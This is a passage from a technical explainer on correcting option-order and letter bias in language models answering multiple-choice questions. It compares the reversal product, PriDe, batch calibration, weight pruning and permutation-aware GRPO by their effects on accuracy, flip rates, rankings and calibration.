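A majority vote over a fixed set of orderings gives one answer per question, so its flip rate is always zero. Sorting the options alphabetically also guarantees a flip rate of zero, with a single call, because every ordering then produces the same prompt. But a model that favours label A would now favour whichever option comes first alphabetically. A flip rate of zero after a correction is therefore not evidence that the correction has recovered the model's belief.

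Wei and colleagues introduced the reversal product, which multiplies an option's probabilities from the two orders. It raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on six datasets by 2.3 to 4.6 points over its average accuracy in the two orders. The product is useful for choosing an answer but exaggerates confidence. If Canberra has a probability of 0.80 in both orders and Sydney has 0.20, rescaling the products to sum to 1 gives Canberra 0.94. Taking the square root of each product before rescaling gives Canberra 0.80 and doesn't change which answer is chosen.

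One method tested for APIs that don't return probabilities keeps the model's first answer unless it is the letter the model chose most often, in which case it uses the model's answer to the reversed list. This rule is flawed when there are only two options. If A is the favoured letter, then whenever reversing the order changes which text the model picks, the rule selects the text that was originally second, whatever it says. The rule lowered the accuracy of all six models on the two-option Winogrande questions when the texts were reversed.

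### Dividing out the preference

PriDe, the method of Zheng and colleagues, estimates the preference once and reuses it:

1. Choose about 5% of the questions and ask each one in all $K$ rotations.
2. For each letter, average the logarithm of its option probability over the rotations, then apply softmax. The result is the letter preference for that question.
3. Average the preferences over the sampled questions.
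4. Ask every other question once, divide each option probability by the preference for its letter, and rescale the results to sum to one.

Step 2 uses the same logarithms as cyclic averaging but groups them by letter instead of by text. Each text appears under every letter, so the beliefs add the same amount to each letter and cancel out. The sampled questions use the answers from cyclic averaging, which takes four calls per question when there are four options. If 5% of questions are sampled and the rest take one call each, the average is 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.15 calls per question.

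In this invented example, the model leans towards A:

| Option | Option probability | Letter preference | Probability divided by preference | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Sydney | 0.45 | 0.40 | 1.13 | 0.29 |
| B. Melbourne | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| C. Canberra | 0.35 | 0.20 | 1.75 | 0.44 |
| D. Perth | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.17 |

The correction changes the answer from Sydney to Canberra. If the model had given Sydney a probability of 0.95 and split the rest evenly, the same correction would have lowered Sydney's probability only to 0.90.

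Zheng and colleagues got stable estimates from between 2% and 20% of the questions. An estimate from one subject area also reduced bias in others, but accuracy could fall slightly when the areas were very different. The researchers therefore recommend re-estimating when the type of question changes.

*Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) describes an even simpler method, which measures the model's preference by averaging its probabilities over the questions it is already answering. This requires no extra calls. Earlier methods replaced the question's content with a placeholder such as "N/A", but Zhou and colleagues found that this could create another bias. When the task was to judge whether a sentence answered a question, and both were "N/A", the model tended to treat them as a match.

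Batch calibration uses each option's average probability, which also reflects how often that option is correct. If C is correct for 55% of the questions, even an unbiased model will give C a high average probability, and the correction will wrongly lower it. Shuffling the options first avoids this problem, and PriDe avoids it by rotating them.

Wei and colleagues tested a related correction that divides by how often the model chose each letter on about 200 other questions. It raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on MathQA from 12.8% to 22.4%, 2.4 percentage points above the 20% expected from guessing among five options.

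### Which preferences a reversal cancels

Reversing four options moves the text at A to D and the text at B to C, and vice versa. The reversal product therefore combines the preference for A with that for D, and the preference for B with that for C. The table gives preferences on a logarithmic scale, where zero means no preference. The last column gives the average preference that the texts originally at A, B, C and D receive over the two orderings.

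| Preference | At A, B, C, D | Left after the reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Steady drift from A to D | 3, 1, −1, −3 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Outer letters over inner ones | 1, −1, −1, 1 | 1, −1, −1, 1 |
| A over all the others | 3, −1, −1, −1 | 1, −1, −1, 1 |

A steady drift in preference from A to D cancels out, because a text that gains from being at A loses the same amount at D. A preference for the outer letters remains in full, because a text at A moves to D, which is also an outer letter. A preference for A alone becomes a weaker preference for both A and D.

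Ok and colleagues checked this by adding artificial preferences to models' logits on MMLU. Adding a preference that drifted steadily across the letters changed none of the reversal product's answers, but almost all of an added preference for the outer letters remained after the reversal. PriDe largely removed every shape of preference they tried. The models' own preferences on four-option questions were a mixture of shapes, and on average about half of a preference, measured by its standard deviation, remained after the reversal.

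### The corrections compared

Ok and colleagues compared the corrections on tests with at least three options, again setting aside 5% of each test's questions to estimate letter preferences. Their version of batch calibration used rotations of the sampled questions, so it took the same amount of computation as PriDe and an uneven answer key couldn't distort it. The table gives changes in percentage points. The change in flip rate is the share of questions that started flipping minus the share that stopped.

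| Correction | Accuracy range | Flip rate | Accuracy | Stable-wrong answers | Model pairs that swap rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 points | – | – | – | 15.4% |
| PriDe | 9.6 points | −0.8 | +0.5 | +0.3 | 15.4% |
| Batch calibration | 8.2 points | −1.3 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 15.4% |
| Reversal product | 8.2 points | −15.0 | +2.8 | +6.2 | 10.6% |
| PriDe, then reversal product | 5.3 points | −15.7 | +2.9 | +6.6 | 10.6% |
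| Batch calibration, then reversal product | 4.6 points | −16.0 | +2.9 | +6.8 | 10.5% |

PriDe and the reversal product both roughly halved the accuracy range, but in different ways. PriDe hardly changed the flip rate, since 3.5% of questions stopped flipping and 2.7% started. But on questions that had flipped before the correction, it reduced the share of answers at the letter the model was biased towards from 34.9% to 22.8%. Placing every correct answer at that letter therefore raised accuracy less, even though the answers still depended on option order.

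The reversal product prevented many of the flips. Applying PriDe first narrowed the accuracy range further, probably because PriDe can remove the outer-letter preferences that reversal does not.

The product increased the number of stable-wrong answers but still raised accuracy overall, because its gains on some questions outweighed its losses on others. Suppose a model answers Sydney in three rotations and Canberra, the correct answer, in one. The question counts as a flip, and the model is right 25% of the time. If the correction settles the answer on Sydney, accuracy on that question falls to 0% and the question becomes stable-wrong. If Canberra had won three rotations, settling on it would have raised accuracy from 75% to 100%. About 39% of the questions that stopped flipping settled on a wrong answer.

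In most of the newly stable-wrong cases, the product made an existing mistake consistent. In about 90% of them, it chose a text that was already the model's single most frequent answer across the rotations and their reversals. About two in five of these questions had been wrong in every rotation, with the model moving only between wrong answers.

### Why model rankings respond differently

The last column of the table shows the share of model pairs in which each model outscores the other on the same test in at least one rotation. PriDe left this share at 15.4%, even though it greatly narrowed the accuracy range.

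The accuracy range comes from moving every correct answer to the same letter, which exposes a letter preference as much as possible. The rotations keep the correct answers spread over the letters, so a preference for A helps on some questions and hurts on others, and much of its effect on the total score cancels out. The remaining change in score comes from individual answers flipping. If two models are one point apart and both flip on 20% of the questions, a small imbalance between gains and losses among those flips is enough to reverse their ranking.

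A model's accuracy can't differ between two rotations by more than its flip rate, so reducing flips leaves less room for rankings to change. The reversal product reduced flips, and the share of model pairs that swapped places fell to 10.6%. Adding PriDe made no clear difference beyond that. The second call is therefore more worthwhile for keeping a leaderboard independent of option order than for only protecting a score against an uneven answer key.

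### What happens to the signs of doubt

A corrected probability should be a better estimate of the model's belief because it is less affected by letter preference, but it isn't necessarily calibrated. Zhang and colleagues combined log averaging with a letter correction, which raised accuracy by 8.7 points on the bank requests and 6.6 on the newsgroup posts. Expected calibration error fell only from 0.251 to 0.223 on the bank requests and rose from 0.276 to 0.285 on the newsgroup posts. If nearly all of the error was overconfidence, the models' average confidence must have risen along with their accuracy. Fitting a temperature to labelled examples reduced the errors to 0.088 and 0.099.

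Khan and colleagues found that averaging over four orderings did improve calibration in two small Qwen3 models. They point out that the average falls when the orderings disagree, while a single probability can't reflect that disagreement. An average of logarithms can stay high even when the orderings disagree, as it did with Canberra's 0.88. This may explain some of the difference between the studies. The flatter average of probabilities can therefore be more useful for deciding whether to trust an answer, even where the average of logarithms better recovers the model's belief.

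Forcing the orderings to agree can erase this information. A majority vote returns Canberra whether it gets all four votes or only two, with one each for Sydney and Perth, but the vote share preserves the difference. In Khan and colleagues' uncompressed models, the share of the four orderings that agreed with the averaged answer predicted whether that answer was correct with an AUC of 0.70 for the smaller model and 0.80 for the larger one. These are only slightly higher than the AUCs given earlier for confidence in a single ordering.

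The original probabilities are also worth keeping after a reversal product. Ok and colleagues found that newly stable-wrong answers had much smaller top-two gaps in the original order than answers that were stable-wrong from the start. Both kinds look equally consistent in the corrected answers alone, but the saved gaps show that the model was less sure of the new ones.

### Editing or retraining the model

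Another approach is to change the model so that it needs only one call per question. Choi, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Selection Bias with Node Pruning and Auxiliary Options*, did this by editing weights. They reordered the options of questions with known answers and compared the model's hidden states when it was right with those when it was wrong. They then zeroed the few rows of the output layer that responded most strongly to the average difference, about 0.002% of the model's weights.

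Bias node pruning raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on the ARC-Challenge science questions from 52.3% to 56.7%. Choi and colleagues also tried adding "I don't know" to the answer options and then ignoring it when they picked the most probable answer. With both changes, accuracy reached 65.3%, and the relative spread of accuracy across the letters fell by more than half. Pruning made almost no difference to Mistral 7B.

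Some of Llama 3's gain may come from repairing a poor first-token reading of its answers. When the researchers matched the model's written reply to the options, it scored 65.7% without any correction. It is also unclear whether the extra option works by letting the model express doubt, since adding "I know the answer" to MMLU questions raised Llama 3's accuracy from 41.8% to 45.6%, more than half the gain from "I don't know". Choi and colleagues measured accuracy and bias, so their results don't show whether the probabilities became better measures of confidence.

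Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, trained models to agree with themselves. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that earn more than the group's average reward. Their version forms the group from five orderings of the same question, the four rotations and a full reversal. An answer earns 1 point if it is correct and loses 1 if it is wrong. It earns another point if it matches the most common answer in the group and otherwise loses one. Leaving out small adjustments for length and format, the rewards are:

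| Answer | Matches the most common answer | Differs from it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | 0 |
| Wrong | 0 | −2 |

When the most common answer is wrong, a correct answer and the common mistake both earn 0, because the reward for agreement cancels the advantage of being right. This could make a model's mistakes more consistent, although the training also rewards correct answers when they are already the most common.

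Correcting for position bias improved both accuracy and consistency. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B over all 24 orderings of the answer options. Consistency is the average share of orderings that give the most common answer. TinyMMLU is a small sample of MMLU, and GPQA is a set of difficult science questions.

| Training | TinyMMLU accuracy | TinyMMLU consistency | GPQA accuracy | GPQA consistency |
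|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 54.2% | 68.9% | 27.3% | 40.0% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 67.3% | 77.9% | 29.5% | 55.6% |
| Permutation-aware GRPO | 67.9% | 81.9% | 32.1% | 57.2% |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary GRPO, which doesn't reward agreement. On GPQA, consistency rose by 17 points over the original model and accuracy by only 5, so the trained model answers much more consistently on questions it still usually gets wrong. Consistency across orderings is also harder to interpret as confidence once training has rewarded it directly.

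The stability carried over only partly to other changes in the prompt. When the trained Llama model judged pairs of answers on the PreferenceBench test, it chose the same answer 87.2% of the time after the answers swapped places and the letters stayed in place, which is the kind of change used in training. When each answer moved with its letter, the model chose the same answer 66.9% of the time.
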